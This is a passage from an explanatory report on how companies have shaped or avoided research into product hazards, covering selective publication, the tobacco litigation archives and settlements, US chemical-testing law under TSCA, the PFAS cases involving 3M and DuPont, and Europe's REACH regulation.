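A company can also run studies itself and publish only the convenient ones. In the model, this works best when each study is as small as possible. One study of 1,000 people would almost certainly reveal the headaches, whereas 1,000 studies of one person would give the company about 450 without a headache to publish. No journal would publish one-person studies, but for the same reason many small trials would serve the company better than a few large ones. Weatherall and colleagues found that this strategy often misled policy makers less than passing on other people's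 work, which also costs less.

In 1954 the tobacco industry committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The committee had real studies to choose from. According to Zócalo Public Square, dozens of good studies have found no link between tobacco and cancer, though hundreds more have found one.

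The model's policy makers are too trusting, since they never ask why someone is sending them a result, as real readers sometimes do. *Comparing the clinical trial characteristics of industry-funded trials and non-industry-funded trials* describes an experiment with otherwise identical abstracts, in which doctors thought less of a study's methods if the abstract mentioned drug company funding. The model shows that selective sharing can sway people who take evidence at face value, but it cannot show how much of the delay in acting on smoking came from selective sharing rather than from smoking's popularity or the industry's political donations.

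### Why sponsored trials can pass quality checks

Companies can fairly reply that their trials are well run. Reviewers usually check whether researchers assigned patients at random, hid the assignments and kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies had satisfactory blinding 25 percent more often than independent ones and did about as well on the other standard checks. This is unsurprising, since drug companies have money and experience, and regulators inspect their work. Teimouri and colleagues note that some authors with industry ties want papers judged only by their quality scores.

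But those checks would not detect most of what Turner and Oostrom found. A checklist scores only published trials, so it does not reveal unpublished ones. Every study in the headache example would pass, including the 26 that the company circulates. The checks also do not usually assess whether the rival drug was weak or whether the research question was worth asking.

Sound methods also don't stop authors from overstating a result. The Cochrane review found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones. A company can therefore run an excellent trial, report the numbers correctly and still give readers the wrong impression. Readers can use quality scores to judge whether to believe a trial's numbers, but not whether the published trials are a fair sample of all those conducted.

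Meat research is an exception: studies with industry ties scored lower than the others, 61 percent compared with 80 percent. Experiments tended to score badly in that sample, and the industry studies included more experiments. Neither the scores nor the study designs explained the difference in conclusions.

Nejstgaard found that the funder's influence may matter more than its money, which suggests also checking what the funder did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. That role is often large. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68 percent had industry funding and 47 percent had industry analysts.

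### Studies that never began

The FDA's files contain unpublished trials, but not trials that a company decided against running. A comparison of those files with the journals, like Turner's, would not count the Vioxx heart trial that Merck decided against as missing, because it appeared in neither. Such a comparison therefore cannot distinguish a company that avoids a dangerous question from one that has nothing to hide.

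Researchers have examined which questions companies choose to fund. Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched three databases, up to September 2017, for research on corporate influence over research agendas in any field. The University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, reports that 19 of the 36 articles they found showed industry favouring research on products and processes it could sell. Because the study was a literature survey, it shows that the pattern occurs in many fields but does not estimate its size.

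*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017), however, found no significant difference between the topics of industry-funded and other long-term studies of diet and obesity, though few of the studies disclosed food industry funding.

Even a clear difference in topics would be hard to interpret. A company that studies its own products may be neglecting other questions, or it may reasonably expect governments to fund research on them. Counting topics also shows only what funders chose to support, and measuring how much research was never done would require an agreed list of questions worth asking.

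### The selection problem in litigation archives

Internal documents can reveal a study that a company decided against, as the Vioxx slide did. In 2010 Jenny White and Lisa Bero used such documents, mostly from lawsuits, to compare the makers of tobacco, drugs, vinyl chloride and lead with industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis, such as mining and sandblasting. They sorted what they found into six broad strategies, including paying for favourable research, suppressing or criticising unfavourable research, and getting helpful findings to policy makers and the press. Legg and colleagues later extended the work to eight industries. The University of Bath's *How corporations influence science, and why they do it* (2021) concludes that corporate influence "is not limited to a few outliers".

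The same tactics turn up in very different industries, but we can't infer from this how common they are within any of them, because firms that nobody sued seldom have to open their files. Suppose 20 of 100 firms manipulate research, and half of those are sued, but only one in 20 of the honest firms is. Archives of documents released through lawsuits would then hold papers from ten manipulators and four honest firms. A historian who took these firms as typical would put the rate of manipulation at 71 percent instead of 20.

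The company documents that people read and quote are not typical of a firm's files. Lawyers for injured people search for the papers that hurt the company most, so they are unlikely to use a routine memo approving a safety study as an exhibit. Historians tend to cite the same papers as the lawyers.

Other gaps make companies look better than they were. The archives lack papers that firms destroyed, withheld as privileged or never had to hand over because they settled early. In *Seeding Science, Courting Conclusions*, Freudenburg (2005) describes how he discovered corporate influence on research through his involvement in a lawsuit. If nobody sues, such influence may stay hidden, as McGoey says the most successful strategic ignorance does.

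## Remedies imposed on the tobacco companies

Tobacco company papers make up most of the archives that researchers use. They became public against the companies' will, through a leak and a series of lawsuits. The lawsuits also closed the industry's research council and banned some of the ways companies had controlled research, but individual companies could still avoid research.

### The leak and the Minnesota lawsuit

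In May 1994 someone anonymously sent confidential Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company's lawyers suspected Merrell Williams, a paralegal who failed to appear for questioning under oath that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994). Glantz gave the papers to the university library so that others could read them, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. Brown & Williamson sued to get them back and lost. In June 1995 the California Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the library put the papers online. A company lawyer, quoted in The Independent's *US tobacco company loses 'addiction' case*, said the decision "invites any person to steal documents and launder them" through the library.

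Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, counts 1,381 documents in the leaked set. In August 1994, the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette makers and their joint organizations, and the lawsuit produced about 35 million pages. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), in *Decades of Deceit*, explain that they and the plaintiffs' other lawyers built the case on documents the companies had not handed over in the previous 40 years of lawsuits.

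Individual smokers had rarely been able to pay for such a search. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the companies had won their cases by making their opponents spend all their money. This tactic was much harder to use against a state and an insurer. The companies still withheld more than 230,000 documents, claiming they were privileged.

### How the crime-fraud exception worked

To remove legal privilege under the crime-fraud exception, the side that wants the documents must show that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it consulted the lawyer, or committed one afterwards. It must also show that the lawyer's help furthered the wrongdoing or was closely related to it. The best evidence may be in the withheld documents, so courts usually proceed in stages.

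In May 1997 the Minnesota judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ruled that the plaintiffs had shown enough to justify a private inspection of the documents. He cautioned that he had not concluded anyone had committed a crime or fraud, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. He appointed a special master, Mark Gehan, to hear the companies' answer and recommend what to release.

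The companies wanted a ruling on each document. Fitzpatrick calculated that even at five minutes per document this would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years of work for one lawyer. He decided to sort the documents by subject and have Gehan read samples and rule on whole categories. The federal court in charge of the Dalkon Shield cases had set a precedent by dealing with A.H. Robins's papers in batches. The tobacco companies declined to suggest any categories, so Fitzpatrick used the plaintiffs' list.

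Gehan began with about 2,000 documents from Liggett, a cigarette maker that had settled with the state and given up its claim to privilege. The other companies, which shared a common defence with Liggett, had not given up theirs. In September 1997 Gehan's *Report of Special Master* rejected the claim of privilege for five of the 14 categories and upheld it for nine. The table shows seven of them.

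| Category | Documents he read | Claim of privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Already found not privileged by other courts | All 292 | Rejected |
| No lawyer named as author or recipient | 6 of 122 | Upheld |
| Scientific research | 8 of 187 | Rejected |
| Communications among the companies' lawyers | 42 | Upheld |
| Special projects | 27 | Rejected |
| Public statements | 4 | Rejected |
| Children | 3 | Rejected |

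The exception was unnecessary for some of the rejected categories. The documents on children, for example, only forwarded or commented on proposed state laws, so they contained no legal advice to protect.

For the special projects Gehan did rely on the exception. He asked whether the companies had more likely than not engaged in "criminal or fraudulent conduct", and he counted failure to do appropriate research into the safety of their products as such conduct. Avoiding research, which usually limits the evidence available to a company's opponents, therefore helped them obtain more in this case. He also declined to require every element of traditional fraud, partly because Minnesota's consumer law applies whether or not anyone was actually deceived.

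Gehan accepted the companies' evidence that the grants recommended by CTR's scientific advisory board were not a cover for the industry. But he concluded that company lawyers had entirely controlled the special projects and had chosen them for their "favorable prospects". He also thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that none of the companies had done significant research of its own.

His reasoning has critics outside the industry. In *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, Imwinkelried and McCall object that he relied only on the traditional rules of privilege, and that the message of the case neglects the public interest in product safety research.

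### The 39,000 documents

In December 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered the release of 834 Liggett documents. In February 1998 Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 of the other companies' documents, roughly one in six. The Associated Press noted that many groups of documents stayed protected.

In this second report Gehan also addressed the alleged gentleman's agreement against in-house animal research. The plaintiffs had produced a 1970 memo by a British American Tobacco (BAT) scientist that referred to a "tacit agreement" among the heads of the American companies. According to the memo, the president of Philip Morris complained to the president of R.J. Reynolds about Reynolds's animal laboratory, and Reynolds closed it in a "sudden reorganization". The laboratory, known as the mouse house, had opened in 1967. In its early tests, animals that breathed smoke had developed emphysema. Twenty-six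 scientists lost their jobs when it closed.

R.J. Reynolds said it had closed the laboratory for business reasons. Gehan found that the companies had probably agreed to avoid or cut back research on smoking and health, and that they had not rebutted the evidence. That finding is stronger support for the pact than Farone's second-hand testimony. But Gehan was deciding who could read the documents, and the case settled before a jury reached a verdict.

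The companies said they would not hand over the 39,000 documents voluntarily, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). Greg Little, a lawyer for Philip Morris, said the memos contained lawyers' views on the strengths and weaknesses of the case and that releasing them would seriously damage the defence, according to Stawicki's report on the court's temporary stay (*Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents*, 1998). Robert Weber, for R.J. Reynolds, complained that neither the judges nor the special master had looked at the documents (Los Angeles Times, *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents*).

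Weber overstated this, since Gehan had read samples and Fitzpatrick had looked at some documents. But nobody outside the companies and their law firms had read most of them. A ruling by category can expose genuine legal advice that someone filed under science, or protect a damaging experiment filed under government regulation. To limit the exposure of legal advice, Gehan suggested that the judge check each Liggett document for relevance, and black out parts if necessary, before a jury saw it. That protected the companies at trial but did not help them once their opponents had the papers.

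The Minnesota Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility" but did not decide whether Fitzpatrick's method was proper. On 6 April 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to block the release of the documents. The companies also had to give them to a congressional committee, which put them on the internet. The case settled on 8 May, just before it was to go to the jury. The companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million.

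Some of the released documents were plainly scientific. In 1955 Alan Rodgman, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote a report called "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". The company's list of privileged documents left out the title and described the report as work for the legal department. Ciresi and colleagues concede that Rodgman's 1950s reports look fairly innocuous today, but point out that he wrote them years before the Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

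Another document described how R.J. Reynolds told a researcher in the mid-1960s to leave his work on nitrosamines, which are carcinogens in smoke, in his laboratory notebooks and not write a final report. The notebooks would be much harder than a report for an outsider to find and understand.

One document weakens Gehan's conclusion in CTR's favour. It says that under one of CTR's presidents, research proposals that seemed "dangerous" went to the law firm Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan before the scientific board could consider them. CTR's lawyers had told Gehan that they reviewed proposals on nicotine and the nervous system from 1978 to 1982, and that their advice concerned competition law. That may be true of those proposals, but "dangerous" is an unusual description of a competition-law problem.

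### What the Master Settlement Agreement says about science

In November 1998 the largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, while denying every allegation of wrongdoing. Most of the agreement concerns payments and marketing, but several clauses apply to research.

Section III(o) dissolves CTR, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, another body through which the companies had funded science. It forbids the companies to "reconstitute CTR or its function in any form". It also requires them to have the three bodies preserve any records relevant to lawsuits over smoking and health. The member companies keep any privilege they had over those records.

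Section III(p) allows new trade associations but regulates them. The industry's law firms had served both CTR and the companies, but a new association's lawyers cannot represent a member company at the same time. Its officers cannot work for a member. The association must keep minutes of its board meetings for at least five years, and for its first seven years state competition authorities can inspect its unprivileged papers if they have good reason to suspect a violation. These rules do not stop the companies' own lawyers from meeting without an association, as the Committee of Counsel did.

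Section III(q), the clause most closely related to hazard research, forbids a company to make any agreement with another tobacco manufacturer that has the purpose or effect of suppressing research into smoking and health. It also forbids agreements to limit research into new products or to limit competition in providing information about health hazards. The table applies the clause to conduct described earlier, all of which predates it.

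| Conduct | Would III(q) forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The promise of 1953 not to present one's own cigarettes as less risky than a rival's | Yes, because it limits competition in health information |
| The alleged pact against in-house animal research | Yes, if someone proved it |
| Philip Morris's failure to publish INBIFO's results on sidestream smoke | No, because one company acted alone |
| Philip Morris's closure of DeNoble's laboratory | No, for the same reason |
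| Lawyers for several companies sharing privileged material for a joint defence | No, the clause expressly allows such arrangements |

The clause also specifies that it does not oblige any company "to conduct any research" or to disclose anything privileged. It treats the suppression of science like a cartel offence, which requires an agreement between companies, so a company that decides by itself never to study a hazard complies fully. But a duty to do research could have backfired, because the companies had for decades cited the research they paid for as proof of good faith.

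Section III(r) prohibits material misrepresentations about the health consequences of using tobacco. It does not limit First Amendment free speech rights or any position a company takes before a court, legislature or regulator, so a company could still dispute the science in front of a jury.

Under section IV the companies had to put online the documents they had already produced in the states' lawsuits, and to add those from later smoking cases within 45 days of producing them. They could leave out anything they still claimed was privileged, a trade secret or confidential business information. The duty ended on 30 June 2010.

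The companies also had to fund a new foundation with $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion, before adjustments, for public education. The foundation's tasks include research into why young people smoke. State officials fill six of the 11 seats on its board and choose the other five members, so the companies do not choose the research they pay for.

### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. In 2006 Judge Kessler found that they had run a fraudulent scheme for half a century, which included suppressing research and destroying documents. Her findings decided the case, whereas Gehan's had only settled a dispute over privilege.

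Judge Kessler could not make the companies give up their profits from the fraud. The government had asked for $280 billion, but in February 2005 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the law did not allow it. The law lets judges issue orders to "prevent and restrain" racketeering, and the majority held that such orders must be aimed at future violations, while the sum taken from past profits is based only on past wrongdoing. The government had argued that losing so much money would deter the companies from committing fraud again, which seems reasonable, but the majority thought almost any penalty could be justified that way. Kessler concluded that the ruling also prevented her from ordering the companies to pay for a large programme to help smokers quit.

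The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* sets out the remedies she could order. It repeats the MSA's ban on rebuilding CTR, extends that ban to the other two bodies, and prohibits words such as "light" and "low tar". It also goes further than the MSA by forbidding each company, even acting alone, to run any public relations or marketing effort that "misrepresents or suppresses information concerning cigarettes". This would cover a misleading advertisement based on selected studies, but probably not a company that ended an experiment and said nothing to the public.

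Kessler extended the duty to publish documents until 1 September 2016. The companies also had to post a list of the documents they withheld, with enough detail for an opponent to judge each claim of privilege. They had to review their trade secret claims every three years. Like the MSA, Kessler's order does not require the companies to do any research.

In 2009 the appeals court upheld the trial judge's findings of liability and most of her order. It told her to dismiss the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute from the case, since neither still existed, and to exempt conduct abroad that had no real effect in the United States. It also sent back her requirement that shops display corrective statements, because she had not considered the shopkeepers' rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

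The corrective statements were due to start in newspapers in December 2006 and on television by February 2007. The companies repeatedly appealed over the wording, objecting that early versions amounted to forced confessions. In 2015 the appeals court removed an introduction saying that the companies had deliberately deceived the public. As in its ruling on the profits, it reasoned that the law allows only remedies that prevent future violations. The newspaper and television statements appeared in November 2017, nearly 11 years late. Statements on websites and cigarette packs followed in 2018, and signs went up in shops in 2023.

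Kessler had chosen five subjects for the statements: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and secondhand smoke. The statements therefore covered what the companies had denied about cigarettes, but not how they had suppressed research and kept the evidence from the public.

### What researchers found in the archive

The Minnesota settlement also created two public depositories for the companies' papers, one in Minnesota and one in Guildford, England. Researchers had to travel to use them, and Kessler's order required BAT to admit only 12 visitors a day at Guildford. Most researchers now use UCSF's online library, which grew out of the leaked Brown & Williamson papers. Its tobacco collection holds 14 million documents, according to the library. In May 2025 Glantz put the total for all industries at 24.2 million.

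Researchers have used the documents to study more than laboratory science. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* describes how Lee and Collin compared BAT's internal sales figures for China with official import records. The large gap suggested smuggling on a scale that no public source would have shown. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* used the archive and trial testimony to trace who had written reports published under other names.

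The exceptions for privilege still limit what researchers can learn. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* examined how companies tried to shape a scientific report on less harmful tobacco products. The companies had withheld drafts of their presentations to the committee and of Philip Morris's reaction to its report. The available documents showed close coordination among scientists, lawyers and executives, but the researchers acknowledge they could not show that this coordination changed the committee's conclusions.

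The archive also covers the past much better than the present. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* reports that searches repeated in December 2012 found no documents newer than those found almost two years earlier. A later agreement extended the federal disclosure duties from 2016 to 2021, but companies still had to add only documents that came out in certain legal proceedings. Japan Tobacco is not a party to the MSA, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* lists the resulting lack of transparency among the company's advantages over its rivals.

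### Company-funded research after CTR

Philip Morris started its External Research Program in 2000, soon after CTR closed. Scientists outside the company applied for grants and other scientists reviewed the applications, much as at CTR. Its manager, Max Eisenberg, had previously run the Center for Indoor Air Research. Critics saw the program as the old system under a new name. Philip Morris replied that the reviewers were independent, that grantees could publish what they found, and that it needed the research to develop less harmful products.

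The Master Settlement Agreement bars the companies from rebuilding the "function" of the Council for Tobacco Research, but does not define the word. If it means paying outside scientists for research on smoking, Philip Morris's research programme had the same function. But the Council's function could also have been to let competitors fund research jointly, so that no single company would be responsible for a bad result. Philip Morris's programme did not do this, because it had only one sponsor. Philip Morris itself ended the programme in about 2008, and no court had to choose between these readings.

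The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was much larger. In 2017 Philip Morris International, by then separate from the American company, promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The WHO nevertheless advised governments not to work with the foundation, because of the conflict of interest. The foundation replied that its rules gave the company no control over its research or spending.

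Even if Philip Morris International never interfered with a study, it had chosen to fund a foundation whose purpose suited its business. The foundation promoted research on alternatives to cigarettes while its only major donor was selling a heated tobacco product. CTR's ordinary grants raised much the same problem. Unlike CTR's sponsors, who denied that smoking had been proved to cause disease, Philip Morris International publicly accepted that it does. In 2023 the foundation took a final grant of $122.5 million and ended its funding from the company. It later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

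### The Canadian settlement of 2025

Canada's three largest cigarette companies sought protection from their creditors in 2019, after losing a class action by smokers in Quebec. On 6 March 2025 an Ontario judge approved plans to settle all the claims against them (Morawetz, 2025, *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited*). The companies will pay C$32.5 billion over about 20 years to settle claims of roughly C$1 trillion, far more than they could pay (Lici, 2025, *Historic settlement approved, tobacco companies live on*). The plans took effect on 29 August 2025, according to the blog post *It's official!* (2025).

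Davies, a law firm that worked on the settlement, says that about C$24 billion will go to the provinces and territories, more than C$4 billion to the Quebec smokers and C$2.5 billion to other Canadian smokers. More than C$1 billion will fund the Tobacco Cy-Près Research Foundation of Canada, a non-profit that will support research on diseases caused by tobacco, for the benefit of people who have claims but do not qualify for direct payments. The court has to approve how the foundation is set up, according to a report by the court-appointed monitor FTI Consulting. The companies supply the money, as they did for CTR, but the court oversees the foundation's creation instead of a committee of company lawyers.

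The plans did not create a public archive like Minnesota's. The Canadian Cancer Society and the Heart and Stroke Foundation asked for changes to the settlement, but the judge treated their recommendations with caution because the charities were not creditors. One of the three companies, JTI-Macdonald, belongs to Japan Tobacco, a group that the American settlement had left out, so a disclosure clause could have opened some of the group's files.

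## Laws that require chemical makers to test and report

A law on chemicals can require a manufacturer to find out what its products do to people and to tell the authorities what it already knows. No court or settlement required the American cigarette companies to do such research.

A law that requires companies to report hazards but not to test for them can discourage testing. Suppose a company wonders whether its solvent causes cancer. If it runs a rat study and finds tumours, it must report them, and the regulator may then restrict the solvent. If it runs no study, it has nothing to report and breaks no law. The duty to report makes a bad result worse for the company, which strengthens the incentive not to test described in the earlier hypothetical example.

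Wagner makes this objection to the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which companies generally have to submit only "available" information on new and existing chemicals. She describes a similar problem under a separate law on public disclosure of toxic chemicals. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected EPA's decision to list the chemical DMP as hazardous because the only two studies of it were poorly documented Soviet work from the 1960s. A company could therefore avoid that law's requirements by making sure nobody did better research.

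### Section 8(e) and the duty to tell

Section 8(e) of the 1976 act requires a company to inform EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover et al., 2016), written by four former EPA officials and colleagues, gives the vinyl chloride affair as one of the reasons for this requirement.

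The evidence need not be conclusive. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that sees a significant increase in tumours in an animal study should consider reporting it at once, even if the tumours are benign. The company should not first weigh the result against other evidence and decide that the risk is small, or discount the result because it believes nobody is exposed to the chemical.

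In recent enforcement cases, EPA had found companies doing that. Some companies replied that the agency had changed its interpretation and exposed them to penalties they could not have foreseen. They also said the fines were so high that they deterred firms from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but accepted that it needed to offer an incentive.

The result was a one-time partial amnesty. A company that signed up by May 1991 would search its files and pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. Outside the programme, the law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, or about $9 million for a single study withheld for a year. The cap favoured companies with the most to hand over, since after about 167 animal studies each additional one carried no further penalty. EPA (1991) later extended the deadline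 to February 1992 because some companies had so many records to review.

More than 120 companies took part in the amnesty and handed over more than 10,000 studies. Auer and colleagues put the total number of substantial-risk reports between 1977 and 2016 at over 20,000, so the amnesty seems to have produced about half of them.

The number of studies submitted shows that the reporting requirement had worked badly for 14 years, but companies had not necessarily hidden 10,000 real dangers. Because the penalty was $6,000 a study, with a cap on the total, a cautious lawyer would have sent in any study that might have needed reporting. Some of the studies had probably stayed in the files because a company toxicologist honestly thought the results were unimportant.

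### Section 4 and the duty to test

The 1976 act also let EPA order companies to test their chemicals, but section 4 required the agency to show for each order that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. EPA also had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment might be exposed.

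EPA therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could demand more. The agency did not have to prove harm, and it could infer that people were exposed if the probability was "more than just theoretical", according to its *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules*. But it had to support these findings in a formal rule, invite comments and be ready to defend the rule in court.

Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the results for 25 years. GAO (1980) found that no chemicals had been tested. The later figures come from GAO's *Toxic Substances*, its *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) and GAO (2005).

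| Date | Progress under the 1976 act |
|---|---|
| October 1980 | No chemicals tested |
| 1991 | EPA had received test results for 22 chemicals |
| May 1994 | EPA had issued 30 rules covering 121 chemicals |
| 2005 | EPA had required tests of 185 chemicals, out of about 82,000 on its inventory |

The last figure is about 0.2 percent. It leaves out some 60 chemicals that companies agreed to test under negotiated agreements, and the inventory includes many substances that nobody makes any more. But data were scarce even for the most widely used chemicals. In 1998 EPA looked for six basic kinds of information on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found all six for 7 percent and none for 43 percent.

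EPA officials told GAO that a test rule could take two to ten years. Industry representatives answered that the agency already had enough power, because it could order companies to hand over existing data and then decide case by case which chemicals needed more data. EPA replied that this meant writing two sets of rules, one after the other.

A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it, and only about 15 percent of the notices included health or safety data. EPA mostly predicted toxicity from the structure of similar molecules. Its officials said that test results showing low toxicity would have improved those predictions, but companies generally did not have to submit such results.

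### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

In 1975 two university scientists who had found a fluorine compound in ordinary people's blood asked 3M whether its products could be the source. 3M soon found such compounds in its own workers' blood. EPA began to pay attention to these chemicals only in the late 1990s, when it received section 8(e) notices about PFOS, the PFAS in Scotchgard. Auer and colleagues report that new studies showed unusual and serious effects in animals and found PFOS in people and wildlife worldwide. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS.

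The duty to report did eventually help, because EPA learned about PFOS from its manufacturer, 3M. In 2006, 3M paid about $1.5 million for 244 reporting violations, most of which it had found in an audit of its own files. Since 1995, EPA had offered reduced penalties to companies that disclosed their own violations.

DuPont used another PFAS, PFOA, to make Teflon in West Virginia. In 1981 it learned of a 3M study in which PFOA had killed some newborn rats and caused eye and facial defects. DuPont moved women out of the areas where it used the chemical. That year it also found PFOA in the blood of female workers and at least one fetus. In the mid-1980s it learned that PFOA had contaminated the water supply of about 30,000 people. EPA said DuPont had reported neither the blood results nor the water contamination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk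 Data*. The allegations came from memos that the residents' lawyers had obtained.

DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA, and that half a century of use had produced no evidence of harm to people. According to EPA (2005), seven of the eight counts were under section 8(e), and the penalty was the largest the agency had ever obtained through its own administrative process.

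DuPont's sales the previous year were $27 billion, so the penalty equalled a little over three hours of sales. The legal maximum of about $313 million would have equalled about four days of sales. Activists estimated a year's profit on Teflon at $200 million, roughly 20 times the penalty. Some of the information had been overdue for more than 20 years.

In one of the projects, DuPont was to spend $5 million over three years on missing research into whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that the tests proved harder than expected. After repeated attempts, EPA and DuPont agreed in 2013 to spend the remaining $1.5 million on instruments for two universities.

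A private lawsuit produced far more knowledge. In 2004 DuPont agreed to pay residents near the plant up to $342 million, part of which funded a health study of about 69,000 people. Three independent epidemiologists then judged which diseases PFOA probably caused, and DuPont agreed not to dispute their conclusions in later cases. By 2012 they had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, but not for most of the others they examined, including birth defects.

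As evidence accumulated, officials sharply lowered the level of PFOA they would accept in drinking water near the plant. In 2002, DuPont had to treat the water or supply other water only if it contained more than 150 parts per billion. EPA lowered that threshold to 0.5 parts per billion in 2006 and 0.07 in 2017. In 2024, it set a national limit of 0.004.

The large payments came later, and the companies did not admit liability:

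| Year | Who paid | Whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DuPont and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off | About 3,550 people near the West Virginia plant | $671 million |
| 2018 | 3M | Minnesota | $850 million |
| 2023 | 3M | Public water suppliers | At least $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | Public water suppliers | $1.185 billion |
| 2025 | 3M | New Jersey | Up to $450 million |
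| 2025 | Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | New Jersey | $875 million, plus cleanup costs |

These sums were mostly for pollution and illness, not for failing to report, so they don't fairly measure the penalty for breaking section 8(e). They show that liability can eventually cost a company far more than an administrative fine. But the people making decisions in 1981 had little reason to fear a settlement in 2023, and the residents could prove their case only because someone had paid for the research.

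### No data, no market

In 2007 the European Union shifted the burden of showing that chemicals are safe from regulators to companies, with a law called REACH. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year cannot sell it without registering it and submitting a file on its hazards, a rule known as "no data, no market". Larger quantities require more information, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess the chemical's safety. For chemicals already on sale, companies had until 2018 at the latest to register.

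Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances in Europe. This number is not directly comparable with the 185 that EPA had ordered companies to test by 2005, because many European files rely on old studies or on predictions from similar chemicals. But a company can no longer sell a chemical in quantity there without submitting data on it.

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, a company can sell a chemical even if its registration file is poor. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked. The agency tends to choose files that look deficient, so the share among all files was probably lower. It originally had to check only 5 percent of files, and the European Commission raised this to 20 percent after the problem became clear. While the agency waits for missing data, the company can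 usually go on selling, much as drug companies can when safety studies required after approval are delayed. REACH also exempts polymers, including many PFAS plastics, from registration.

### What changed in the United States

Congress rewrote the American law in June 2016. EPA can now require tests by issuing an order instead of a rule. It no longer has to find first that a chemical may be dangerous if it needs the results to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It must also decide on each new chemical before the company can sell it, whereas under the old law a company could go ahead if EPA did nothing for 90 days.

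The reform did not adopt the European rule. The law still does not require a standard set of tests for every chemical, and companies can still notify EPA of a new chemical without submitting any test results. EPA must also explain why it needs each test. In 2024 a federal appeals court set aside an EPA order to test a solvent on birds because the agency had not adequately justified the order on the public record.

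EPA announced a testing strategy for PFAS in 2021 and issued its first test order in June 2022, for a chemical used in firefighting foam. By the end of 2024 it had issued only a handful of these orders, although PFAS include thousands of chemicals.

Congress also told EPA to collect information from every company that had made or imported PFAS since 2011. EPA's October 2023 rule requires companies to report what they know or can reasonably find out, but not to run new tests. EPA postponed the start of reporting from November 2024 to July 2025 and then to April 2026. In November 2025 it proposed another start date and several exemptions, including one for imported goods. EPA had estimated that the original rule would cost industry more than $800 million, much of it for importers trying to learn what was in the goods they had bought.

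Wagner and Gold write in *Legal Obstacles to Toxic Chemical Research* that outside researchers still face limited public access to information and a shortage of chemical standards, the reference samples a laboratory needs to identify a substance in water or blood.

### Cost, animals and false alarms

Industry's strongest objection is that testing every chemical would waste money. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and GAO found that when EPA asked for data on a new chemical with uncertain sales, companies often abandoned it. Some of those chemicals may have been safer than the ones already in use. REACH reduces this problem by requiring less information about chemicals made or imported in small quantities. It also helps to make companies share the cost of tests. Wagner notes that American pesticide law does this because competitors would otherwise benefit for free from a reassuring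 study that one company paid for.

Both the 2016 reform and REACH try to limit tests on animals by favouring computer predictions, cell tests and shared results. This conflicts with the need for reliable data on hazards, because the accuracy of predictions depends on the quality of the tests they are based on. In a 2001 industry study, EPA's models predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to trout very accurately but were wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae.

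The rat study that DuPont learned of in 1981 supports the companies' worry about false alarms. 3M's scientists later attributed the eye defects to the way the laboratory had cut the tissue, and the epidemiologists found no probable link with birth defects in people. If DuPont had reported the study, some of the alarm would have been mistaken. EPA responds that a report is an early warning, not a finding of harm, and this one would also have led the agency to ask about a chemical that was in workers' blood and, a few years later, in the local water.

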